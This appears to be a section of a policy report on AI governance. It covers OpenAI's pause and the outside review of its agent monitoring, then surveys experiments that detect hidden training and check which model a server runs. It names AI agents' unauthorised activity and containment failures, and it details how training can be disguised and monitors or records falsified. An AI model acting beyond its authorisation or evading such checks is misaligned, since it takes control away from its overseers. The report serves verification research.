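### Who decides, and who can check

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and when to resume. In August, the month of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic concluded that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both decisions may have been right, since the companies had different models and incidents, but no outside authority had set a standard that either had to meet.

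Outsiders could not follow the September pause while it was happening, either. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. For 22 days, anyone relying on public statements would have thought the pause was still on. The cloud companies that rent chips to OpenAI might not have known about the restart either. A model company that stops its agents can use the same chips for ordinary chat requests, so the chips stay busy and power use may barely change.

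OpenAI let two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, inside for three weeks in July and August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The researchers used OpenAI's devices, which could not leave the building. The nonprofits gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the nonprofits were not free to disclose what it had removed. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, they estimated that 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI later said it had fixed the flaws they found in its production safeguards,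 but the nonprofits had not verified this.

Such access is far better than a press release, but the host offered it and set the terms. A regulator would want the right to return and test the repairs. Ansari's review of tools for overseeing inference identifies a similar limit. Of the 20 tools he rates, 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but they are ready only if the company serving the model cooperates and the user is not too capable.

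OpenAI has been using its records to review its models' past activity since July, and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Heim and colleagues hoped record keeping would achieve this, though they expected cloud companies to do much of it. A cloud company's billing records could not have identified those organisations. Good records do not ensure that anyone acts on them, however. Exame notes that OpenAI has admitted it should have reacted sooner to earlier containment failures.

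OpenAI has since asked for some of its practices to become law. Its *Pacing our model development* calls for changes to California's SB 53 that would, among other things, require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external uses, including all internal uses with tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its own advisory group may review the resulting decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A legal duty would stop companies from abandoning monitoring when it became expensive, but they would still be monitoring themselves.

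A government could make the cloud company a more useful backstop by requiring model companies to run internal research under a separate cloud account. The cloud company could then shut down a research cluster on a regulator's order without interrupting the service that customers use, and could confirm that the cluster stayed off. The model company would be less free to move chips between research and customer service, which matters a great deal when chips are scarce. It might also be tempted to run a forbidden research job under the account that serves customers, where the cloud company would have to recognise the job from how the chips behave.

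## Experiments that tell training from serving

Recognising a job without reading the customer's code or data means relying on physical traces, such as the power chips draw and the amount of data they exchange. Researchers have tried two ways of using these traces. Workload classification identifies the kind of job, while interconnect limits cap the traffic between groups of chips so that serving can continue but large-scale training becomes too slow to be worthwhile. Most of the evidence for both dates from 2026.

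### What the 95% figure measured

Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies in 2023 and 2024 and found that the companies often already collected the necessary data. A frontier pre-training run should stand out in this data because it keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a nearly constant rate, with a regular pattern of traffic among them and little traffic to the internet.

To build a classifier, a provider records jobs whose type it knows and reduces each recording to a set of numbers, such as average power or how regularly the power rises and falls. A machine learning program then finds which combinations of numbers go with each type of job. The provider tests the program on recordings not used in that step.

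The main result Heim and colleagues cite comes from Weiss and co-workers, who in 2022 reached 95% accuracy on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a collection of measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Heim and colleagues describe this as accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads "across ten different model architectures". A classifier can learn to tell one neural network design from another without learning whether the chips are training the network or running it, so the figure is not evidence that anyone had separated training from serving. Ansari later repeated the figure as accuracy "in identifying AI training", a stronger claim than Heim and colleagues made.

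A classifier with 95% accuracy can also produce far more false alarms than correct detections when undeclared training runs are rare. If a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 10 are undeclared training runs, a classifier that gets 5% of each kind wrong would flag nine or ten of those runs, along with about 500 other jobs. Heim and colleagues thought an error rate of 5% might be prohibitive if each mistake meant reporting a customer to a regulator. They also noted that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. They suggested asking customers to declare what they run and using the classifier to pick out declarations that need a closer look.

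### Training against everything else

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classification against customers who disguise their work. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They read nine counters that Nvidia builds into its GPUs, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs, of which 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise the training.

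The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree asks yes-or-no questions about a recording, such as whether the average power is above some level, and the forest combines the trees' answers. It sorts recordings into training and everything else, so unlike the MIT result it separates training from inference. Across the whole collection it was right 98.2% of the time. It identified 98.9% of the training recordings and mislabeled 3.1% of the others as training. Classifiers that had learned from eight of the GPU models worked almost perfectly on the ninth. This matters because a regulator could not record examples on every new chip before the chip went into service.

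A false-alarm rate of 3.1% is still high for a serving fleet. If 10,000 chips were all serving customers, the classifier would flag about 310 of them at any moment. A regulator could reduce this number by waiting for several flags in a row, provided the errors were random. But if a particular service always resembled training, the classifier would keep flagging it however long the regulator waited.

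Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new ways to hide training and then retrained the classifier on them, producing 20 families of disguise in total. The classifier recognised every kind it had been trained on. On new kinds, its average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% including disguises they designed with full knowledge of an earlier classifier. It caught the hardest of these only 43% of the time.

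Disguised training was much easier to catch when it used several GPUs at once, with a detection rate of at least 99.6%. Rahman and Tajdari consider this good news for governance because single-GPU training matters much less. The result is encouraging, but their largest machines had eight GPUs, while a frontier training run uses thousands.

All these numbers depend on counter readings that nobody has tampered with. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, even on an H100. This may not be a problem for a cloud company monitoring a tenant, because the company controls the host, but it is a problem for a government monitoring the cloud company. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method would need counters that the operator cannot alter, a signed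 channel for the readings, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine.

Monfared and colleagues tried to measure GPU use without trusted counters. A challenger sends the GPU fresh computing puzzles and times the answers. A chip that is busy with other work returns its answers late, and a puzzle that fills the chip's memory shows whether that memory was free. The method shows how much of a GPU is in use, but they did not test whether it can tell training from inference.

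### Measuring from outside the chip

A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software by clamping its own sensor around a power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this on one Nvidia H200, sampling the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier first separates AI from non-AI workloads, then training from inference. It sorted 97% of recordings correctly into these three classes, including recordings of models it was not trained on.

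Training was recognisable mainly by a dip in current when the software applied the gradient to the weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the arithmetic units do less work. Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded four kinds of disguised training. For three of the four kinds, a classifier trained on the other three detected the disguised training at least 99% of the time. For the remaining kind, it did so between 48% and 88% of the time, and adding a rule that checks for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

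These classifiers transferred badly to another experiment. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings, also from an H200. The version whose training data included disguised training classed every recording of prefill as training. The version without those examples flagged only 2.4% of prefill, but entirely missed a run in which training shared the chip with inference. Kimpson's measuring equipment differed from theirs, which may explain part of this. Still, prefill is the part of serving one would expect a classifier to confuse with training, since both run long stretches of text through the model in parallel. An operator that keeps separate chips for prefill would have a group of machines that looked like they were training all day.

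Kimpson's own method instead checks whether the chip is doing what its operator declared. The verifier records the declared work in advance, in this case prefill, decode and idling. A program then scores how much each new five-second window differs from those recordings, and raises an alarm when three of five successive scores are too high. The method needs no examples of training. With complete recordings of the declared work, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference on the test day, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

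If that rate held for 10,000 chips, inspectors would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The true rate for serving could be much lower or higher, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours. The method also depends on what the verifier includes in the first recordings. When Kimpson left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for nearly all of the chip's idle time. When the recordings included some training, the monitor could miss hidden training without showing any sign of a fault.

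All of Kimpson's AI recordings came from one small model with 168 million parameters. A commercial operator serves many models under changing load, and the verifier would have to record every kind of declared work. An alarm means only that something undeclared is running. The monitor's alarm was on almost continuously during ordinary non-AI work, so a physics simulation could set it off as readily as a secret training run.

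### Measuring a whole site

A meter on a whole building's power supply would be more practical than sensors on every GPU, which would be expensive and intrusive. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the total draw of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, which does not by itself identify the site as an AI data centre. How the power varies over time is more informative. In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between computing at high power and exchanging gradients at lower power. Serving has no such shared cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

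*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. In five-minute observations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and raised false alarms in 1% of observations that contained no training. At that rate, a site that only served models would set off about three false alarms a day. Disguise could hide training in up to 73% of observations, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87% of disguised runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%.

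All the power traces were simulated. For training, Kimpson and colleagues adapted a model that other researchers had made to study electricity grids. They had no such model for inference, so they built one and chose the size of its fluctuations themselves. They tried to make inference hard to tell from training, but nobody knows yet whether inference at a real serving site is even harder to tell apart.

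| Experiment | Signal | Training separated from inference? | Overall result | Disguised training of a kind new to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Supercloud data, as cited by Heim and colleagues | Measurements from servers | Not claimed | 95% accuracy | No result cited |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on nine GPU models | Yes, with non-AI work counted alongside inference | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 100% caught |
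| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current of one GPU | Yes, in three classes | 97% accuracy | 48% to 100% caught, or 98% to 100% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current of one GPU | Only declared from undeclared work | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% caught |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a site | Yes, by the rhythm of training | At least 96% caught | At least 87% caught over a day |

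The percentages can't be used to rank the experiments, because each one used its own workloads and disguises, and the last two columns count five-second recordings in some rows and whole runs in others.

### From export chips to agreements

A classifier can only detect training, but an interconnect limit can also obstruct it, because copies of a model exchange gradients during training but not when serving users. The limit keeps links fast within each group of chips large enough to hold one copy of the model, often called a pod, and slows the links between pods.

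Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the idea to a 2024 working paper by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, who called it the "Fixed Set". A manufacturer would join a small number of chips tightly together so that nobody could easily network them with others. The paper was about chips that governments might exempt from export controls. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield described the same idea in the form of export chips with few fast connections.

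Later in 2024, Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, applied it to agreements in which one government would show another that its data centres were serving models and not training new ones. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the pair worked out in theory why a limit could block training while allowing inference, and calculated tentative values. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also identified fast communication between chips as an important point for verification and enforcement.

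The change of setting matters because a manufacturer can build a Fixed Set only into new chips, while the parties to an agreement can limit the network of an existing data centre. A network limit would therefore be one of the few tools that apply to the installed chips that Nvidia and TSMC have little or no control over.

DeepSeek trained successfully on export chips with links of 400 gigabytes per second, but that is little evidence of how well training would work under a limit of one megabyte per second between pods, which is 400,000 times lower.

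### The arithmetic for a large model

In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's DeepSeek-R1 example, a training node sends and receives 1.34 terabytes of gradients in each ten-second step, and each of the 72 chips in a serving node handles 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token:

Training traffic = 2 × 1.34 × 10¹² ÷ 10 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second

Serving traffic = 72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second

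Training traffic is thus nearly 190,000 times serving traffic. The assumptions are all approximate, and a step could easily take three times as long, but an error of that size would barely matter when the gap is this wide.

The gap also gives the two sides a lot of room to negotiate. If a limit allowed 2.7 gigabytes per second, about 1,900 times what the serving node needs, each training step would still take 1,000 seconds instead of 10, and a three-month run would take 25 years. At 1 megabyte per second, a single step would take a month.

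### The test of July 2026

To try this on real machines, Sarbakysh and Moskvin rented two nodes, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. A verifier proposes a traffic limit, and the prover (the company making the claim) installs the verifier's monitoring program on every node. The verifier then checks the program's reports to confirm that traffic has stayed below the limit. The program counts bytes without reading them, so the operator can encrypt everything.

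In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's first comparison, training transferred data at 1 gigabyte per second and serving text at 10 kilobytes per second. They then did a fuller set of runs that included a mixture-of-experts model, and training reached 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. From these results they proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second for their cluster, and they suggested an alert for any node that transferred more than 2 gigabytes in an hour.

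Video generation stayed easily within the limit, despite the researchers' concern that image and video files, which are much larger than text, might break it. Video takes so much computation that the files come out slowly, with long gaps between them. Image generation came closer, with peaks near 700 kilobytes per second, or 70% of the limit, while the nodes were handling only one request every two seconds. If traffic rises in proportion to requests, a somewhat busier image service would have exceeded the limit. Even at 700 kilobytes per second, an hour of uninterrupted generation would add up to 2.5 gigabytes and set off the alert.

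The proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second is also too low for the larger node in the paper's own calculation, which has 72 chips and would need 1.4 megabytes per second to serve text at full speed. Raising the limit would easily fix this. Even the image service used about 3,000 times less bandwidth than training at 2 gigabytes per second, so a limit of 10 or even 100 megabytes per second would leave plenty of room for serving and still be far below what training needs. The proposed limit is based on results from four chips, so it can't serve as a general standard for data centres.

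Some ordinary serving needs more than 1 megabyte per second. A node has to load the model before it can answer requests, and at that rate DeepSeek-R1's 671 gigabytes would take almost eight days to arrive. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts. Operators who split prefill and decode between nodes have a similar problem with every request, because they have to send the KV cache from one node to the other. The cache for the long Llama 2 conversation described earlier would take nearly two hours. These operators would have to keep both phases inside one pod. The test did not cover this kind of serving.

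A cap on traffic between pods doesn't limit training within a pod, and pods have to be large enough to hold modern models. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for an inference data centre, gives each pod just enough memory, storage and network capacity to serve models up to a fixed size. Its example is a rack of 72 Nvidia chips for a model with an estimated 6 trillion parameters. At 40% of peak speed, 72 B200s could do about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, a fifth of the EU's threshold. The cap would therefore stop anyone from training new frontier models, but not from training smaller models or adapting existing ones.

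Newer training methods also need less communication. In DiLoCo, copies of the model train separately and combine their results only occasionally. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried it, total traffic between the nodes fell about a hundredfold, from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the training easily, because the occasional exchanges were thousands of times larger than normal text traffic. This is a good result as of 2026, but they warn that further advances could bring training traffic below a limit. A verifier would need to review the limit regularly, as lawmakers need to review training thresholds.

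The prototype's greatest weakness, which the GPU counters share, is that the monitoring program runs on the prover's own machines, so a dishonest prover could falsify the reports. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their version offers no protection against this. They estimate that an engineering team could deploy it with a couple of person-weeks of work. It could serve as a voluntary gesture between companies that mostly trust each other, but a treaty would need much stronger equipment.

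Amodo, an engineering company, took a step toward that equipment in the same year by building a prototype that limits the bandwidth of each tray, a unit that slides into a server rack. The prototype uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors, so the limit runs on a separate device instead of in software on the host. Sarbakysh and Moskvin regard Amodo's success as evidence that the approach is viable, particularly alongside their own traffic measurements, which tested whether a limit would separate training from serving.

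Neither amounts to a serious attack by a capable opponent. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that a review by Amodo ranks this kind of testing among the least developed parts of the field. The paper describes an 18-month project in which one team builds verification systems and another tries to break them.

### What reinforcement learning does to both methods

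Reinforcement learning can make a training run hard to tell from serving. The chips that generate rollouts are doing decode, as they would when serving users, so their power draw and memory use should look similar.

None of the GPU experiments lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training runs. Rahman and Tajdari trained models on fixed datasets and fine-tuned others, and both current-probe experiments used fine-tuning or similar training. The simulated data centre ran training, fine-tuning and inference jobs, but none that combined training with inference, as reinforcement learning does. So the high detection rates apply to the kind of training that dominated until 2024, and nobody has measured how well they hold for reinforcement learning, which has grown quickly since.

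In the earlier example, generating rollouts took two-thirds of the chip time. If a developer used 9,000 chips and ran rollout generation and weight updates on separate machines, a perfect classifier would label 3,000 chips as training and 6,000 as inference. A regulator could use those labels to find out whether any training was going on, but would badly underestimate the size of the run by counting only the chips labeled as training, because the inference is part of the training. If the developer learned from only one rollout in ten, generation would account for about 77% of the FLOP, and European rules would probably count that generation toward the model's training compute.

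Interconnect limits have the same difficulty. A node that generates rollouts takes in problems and sends out text, so its routine traffic should be about as small as that of a node serving customers. The chips that update the weights still have to exchange gradients, but there may be few of these chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their limit might not work against reinforcement learning, which pairs a large amount of inference with a small amount of conventional training, or against fine-tuning methods that change only a small fraction of the weights, but they did not test either case.

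A monitor might recognise reinforcement learning by how often new weights arrive, because the nodes that generate rollouts periodically need the updated weights, while a node serving customers can keep the same weights for months. A strict cap might also slow reinforcement learning a great deal. At 1 megabyte per second, each update of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take nearly eight days, as long as the first loading. The exception for loading models is therefore one of the most important details of any limit. An experiment to check this would need little more than the equipment Sarbakysh and Moskvin already had.

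Even a reliable test would show only whether a site is training or serving. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay about agreements between rival states, argues that knowing how much compute goes to training and how much to inference reveals too little to rule out covert development. This objection is particularly strong for serving, because a site running an approved chatbot and a site running an unreleased model that plans cyberattacks could both pass every test described here, since neither is training. To tell them apart, a verifier has to examine what the chips receive and produce, by tapping the network or rerunning some of the recorded work.

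## Tests of methods for checking what a server runs

A verifier can find out which model a cluster is serving by rerunning, on other hardware, some of the requests the cluster has answered. Researchers call this recomputation, and it has worked well in tests on small open-weight models. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a complete inspection system based on recomputation, but nobody has built the whole system.

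### The basic check

The prover, here the company that runs the servers, goes through four steps with the verifier:

1. The prover declares which model it serves, including the exact weights, software and settings.
2. A device records the traffic into and out of the servers. For each piece of the record it computes a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data, and sends the verifier only the hashes.
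3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover gives the matching data to a computer that the verifier trusts, and fails the check if the data are missing or have a different hash.
4. The trusted computer runs the declared model on the recorded prompts and compares its output with the recorded answers.

The hashes commit the prover to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will choose, so it cannot prepare honest records for the sample alone.

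Checking an answer takes less time than writing it because the verifier already has the whole text and can run it through the model in one pass, as in prefill. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decode.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Rounding complicates step 4. Chips round the result of each operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the sum. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 up to 101.

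Real chips keep more digits, but they do billions of additions for every token. The order of these additions depends on the type of chip, the software, how the operator divides the model among chips, and how many requests the chips process together. Since the number of requests changes, even one server can give different results for the same prompt. In a mixture-of-experts model, the other requests in the batch can also affect which experts process a token.

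The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost the same score, and the text after that token may then differ too. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that commercial models' outputs vary even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Karvonen and colleagues report that 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, produced 80 different answers at this setting.

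Operators can reduce the variation. Thinking Machines showed that suitable software gives identical results for any batch size if the model, software and chip type stay the same. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, store the weights in 16 bits but do the arithmetic in 32, which makes the rounding errors smaller. But commercial services use several kinds of chip and their own software, so Karvonen and colleagues expect verifiers will still have to tolerate some differences.

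### Comparing tokens with a reference

Their test, Token-DiFR, makes use of how models choose tokens. The model gives every possible next token a score. The serving software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

Total = model's score + temperature × random number

The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, called the seed. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them, so an honest provider's results differ from the verifier's only because of rounding.

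At each position, the verifier gives its own copy of the model the text that the provider actually produced up to that point. This keeps an early difference from affecting everything after it. The verifier then calculates:

Margin = total of the token the verifier would pick − total of the token the provider reported

If the two tokens are the same, the margin is zero. If the verifier's totals are 12.30 for "cat" and 12.28 for "dog", and the provider reported "dog", the margin is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. A margin of 5 would be much more suspicious. The verifier caps the largest margins so that a few outliers do not dominate, averages the margins over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

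Karvonen and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 prompts on two types of GPU and with different software, and then again with deliberate faults. Without the faults, the two smaller models matched the reference on about 99% of tokens. For the largest model, the match fell to 97% on an older GPU and 95% with a different software library. Models with weights compressed to 4 bits still matched on 92% or 93% of tokens, so a verifier needs many tokens to tell a compressed model from the original.

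The results below are for the largest model, which was the hardest to check. A score of 1 means the test separated faulty from honest runs perfectly, and 0.5 means it did no better than guessing. The scores cover only test settings that wrongly flag less than 1% of honest batches.

| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
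| KV cache compressed to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In their summary, Karvonen and colleagues report a score above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit compression within 300 tokens, but that score also counts settings with more false alarms. The test missed the temperature change because it had to allow for several kinds of hardware that an honest provider might use. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. A completely different model should be easier to detect than a compressed copy of the right one, but the main experiments did not include a different model.

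The shared seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler test measures the average probability the model assigns to the provider's text. A provider can defeat it by serving a compressed model at a slightly lower temperature, which brings the average back to normal. Token-DiFR still detected the compressed models when Karvonen and colleagues tried this.

They also used the method on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B to the public, at temperature zero, where the verifier needs no seed. Groq's answers were close to the uncompressed model's, and SiliconFlow's were close to an 8-bit version's, as each company advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them formatted prompts with an older template, which probably explains much of the difference, so an accusation that they were secretly compressing the model could easily have been wrong.

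The test needs the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models. A developer of a closed model can check its own service, or let a verifier do so under supervision. The 2026 version of *DiFR* adds that a verifier can check any logged request afterwards if the seeds are synchronised. This would help a regulator investigate an incident, provided the company kept the log.

A mismatch also does not show whether a change is harmful. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* tested Token-DiFR on models that attackers had altered to behave maliciously only after compression. Token-DiFR also flagged honest 4-bit versions of three small models when the reference was an uncompressed model. A verifier therefore needs a reference for every version the rules allow.

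Checks can use far fewer tokens if the provider also records some of the model's internal values. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) proposed compact fingerprints of these values in *TOPLOC*. Karvonen and colleagues' version, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit compression with as few as two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC. But the provider has to change its serving software to record fingerprints. The fingerprints also show only that the declared model processed the text, not that it wrote it, because a provider could generate the text some other way and then run it through the declared model.

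### Cryptographic proofs of inference

In recomputation, a computer that the verifier trusts has to handle the weights and the users' text. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The prover produces a mathematical proof that a particular model turned a particular input into a particular output, and the verifier can check it without seeing the weights.

Producing the proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as the original work, according to Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. A system called zkLLM takes 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove one pass through a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, which assumes a separate proof for every token. Cankaya instead assumes that the prover waits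 for the complete answer and proves a single pass over the whole text, so 803 seconds would cover about 2,000 tokens.

Anchuri and colleagues' alternative, published in March 2026, checks only a small random part of the computation. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. When the server answers a request, it also uses a Merkle tree to commit to every internal value it calculated. A Merkle tree is a structure of hashes that lets the server reveal single entries later and prove that they were in the original list.

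The verifier then sends a random number that selects a path backward through the network, from one neuron in the output layer to one of the neurons feeding it, and so on to the input. For each neuron on the path, the server reveals its value, the values that feed into it and the weights on those connections. The verifier checks that:

Neuron's value = f(sum of each incoming value × its weight)

Here f is a fixed function in the model's design. If the server ran a different model, the numbers should fail to fit somewhere along the path.

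Anchuri and colleagues report that this cuts the time to produce a proof from minutes (about 15 for zkLLM) to milliseconds, though the proofs are moderately larger. A provider could add a few milliseconds to each request, but hardly 15 minutes.

The trade-off is a weaker guarantee. It applies only when the server runs a different model but truthfully reports that model's internal values, and the two models' outputs differ substantially. A compressed copy that picks the same token nine times out of ten may not differ enough.

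The experiments used ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, and Llama-2-7B. The test always distinguished models that behaved very differently. Anchuri and colleagues also tried three ways of forging the internal values, and none succeeded on any of millions of paths. They do not claim that better attacks would fail. Guaranteeing that a language-model server cannot cheat in any way remains an open problem.

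A single random path can easily miss a small change. If a server falsifies one neuron in a layer of 4,000, the path has a 1 in 4,000 chance of passing through it, so the verifier would need to check about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of catching the change.

A dispute is easier to settle if two servers run the same request and at least one is honest. In Anchuri and colleagues' other protocol, a referee repeatedly halves the part of the computation it is searching until it finds the first step where the servers' results differ, then checks that step itself. For a computation of a billion steps, the search takes about 30 rounds.

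### How many records to check

Whichever test the verifier uses, it can check only a small sample of a large service's requests. Suppose that 1% of the records are false, that the checks are independent of each other, and that every check of a false record detects it. The chance that 300 random checks all miss is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The verifier therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, whether the service handled a million requests or a billion. If only 0.1% of the records are false, it needs 3,000 checks for the same chance. Running 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each through the model takes only about 30 seconds on a GPU that processes 10,000 tokens a second.

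Checking only a sample of requests makes even full cryptographic proofs look practical. Each proof takes 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, so three GPUs could produce 300 in a little under a day. Cankaya calculates that at that rate, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. He estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many GPUs for the same number of proofs, if the compute needed per proof keeps growing as it did in zkLLM's tests.

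Real checks are less reliable than the ones in this calculation. If each check detects only half of the false records, the chance that 300 checks miss them all rises to 22% (0.995³⁰⁰), and the verifier needs about 600 checks to bring it back to 5%. False alarms are also a problem. A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest records would raise about three alarms in 300 checks of an honest company, the same number that a perfect test would raise if 1% of the records were false. The verifier would need a second, more precise test to tell these cases apart.

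Short answers are particularly hard for Token-DiFR to check. With 100 tokens, its score for 4-bit compression on the largest model was only 0.79. The verifier can combine many answers to get enough tokens, but this tests the batch as a whole. If the provider used the wrong model for 1% of the answers, the other 99% would mostly hide the difference.

The checks also have to be independent. If the verifier takes all 300 records from one hour, it will miss a violation that happened in another. Even with good sampling, 300 checks on a service with a billion requests a day have almost no chance of finding a violation confined to one request. Choosing records in proportion to their length would help with very long tasks. A task of a billion tokens makes up 0.1% of a day's trillion tokens, so 3,000 checks would have a 95% chance of including part of it.

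The calculation applies only to recorded work. If a company runs a secret model on servers whose traffic is not recorded, all 300 checks can still pass.

### Recording everything and finding spare capacity

Most of Cankaya's system is meant to make unrecorded work difficult. He designed it for agreements between rival states, where a government and all its companies might cheat together and neither side trusts the other's chips. The system therefore cannot rely on chips that sign statements about their own software.

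Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, would sit on the links into and out of each group of servers. A group used for serving could have a few hundred chips, enough to keep the heavy traffic between chips inside the group. The taps would hash all the traffic without interpreting it, using fixed circuits with no software to attack. The prover would keep the original data and a list of what each stretch of hashes represents, such as the answer to a particular request.

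When the verifier chose a sample, separate computers inside the data centre would rebuild the requests and run them again. Cankaya wants the reruns to match the original answers exactly, because any tolerated difference leaves room to hide information in the answers. He argues that this is possible without slowing the service if the operator avoids some sources of randomness and logs the hardware type, software versions, batch sizes and how the model was split across chips. He has demonstrated exact matching with an emulator for Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, but has not yet made the emulator efficient.

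A server could also do extra work between recorded requests. The verifier could check for this by comparing the computation and memory the recorded jobs needed with what the hardware can do. If a group of chips can generate 720,000 tokens a second and the records account for 500,000, about 30% of its capacity is unexplained. That capacity may have been idle, since demand rises and falls, so the comparison shows only how much undeclared work was possible. Cankaya only sketches this part of the system because other researchers have yet to publish their work on it.

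Memory challenges could add some evidence. The verifier fills a server's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the replies. A server using part of its memory for something else would have to fetch the missing pieces from slower storage or another machine. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours, so operators would not want to run these challenges often.

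The taps are useless if the prover can communicate with its servers some other way. Cankaya would therefore have guards, cameras and inspectors watch who enters the building and whether anyone has changed the cables. Sensors would detect suspicious radio and sound signals, while filters and jamming would weaken any signals sent through the air or the power lines.

He thinks it is much more realistic to keep secret communication below kilobits per second than to eliminate it. That limit would prevent a secret mass-market service, but one kilobit per second is still enough to send about 60 tokens a second, or 5 million a day. Someone who wanted a short answer to one very hard problem would need much less.

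| Part of the system | What exists | What is still only a design or a sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing tokens | Token-DiFR, tested on models with up to 30 billion parameters | Use on frontier models by a hostile verifier |
| Exact reruns | An emulator for a model with 4 billion parameters | A fast version for large models |
| Network taps | Commercial taps in stock exchanges and telephone networks | Taps that two rival states could both rely on |
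| Memory challenges | Early experiments by Amodo, the engineering company | Telling one server's memory from another's over a network |
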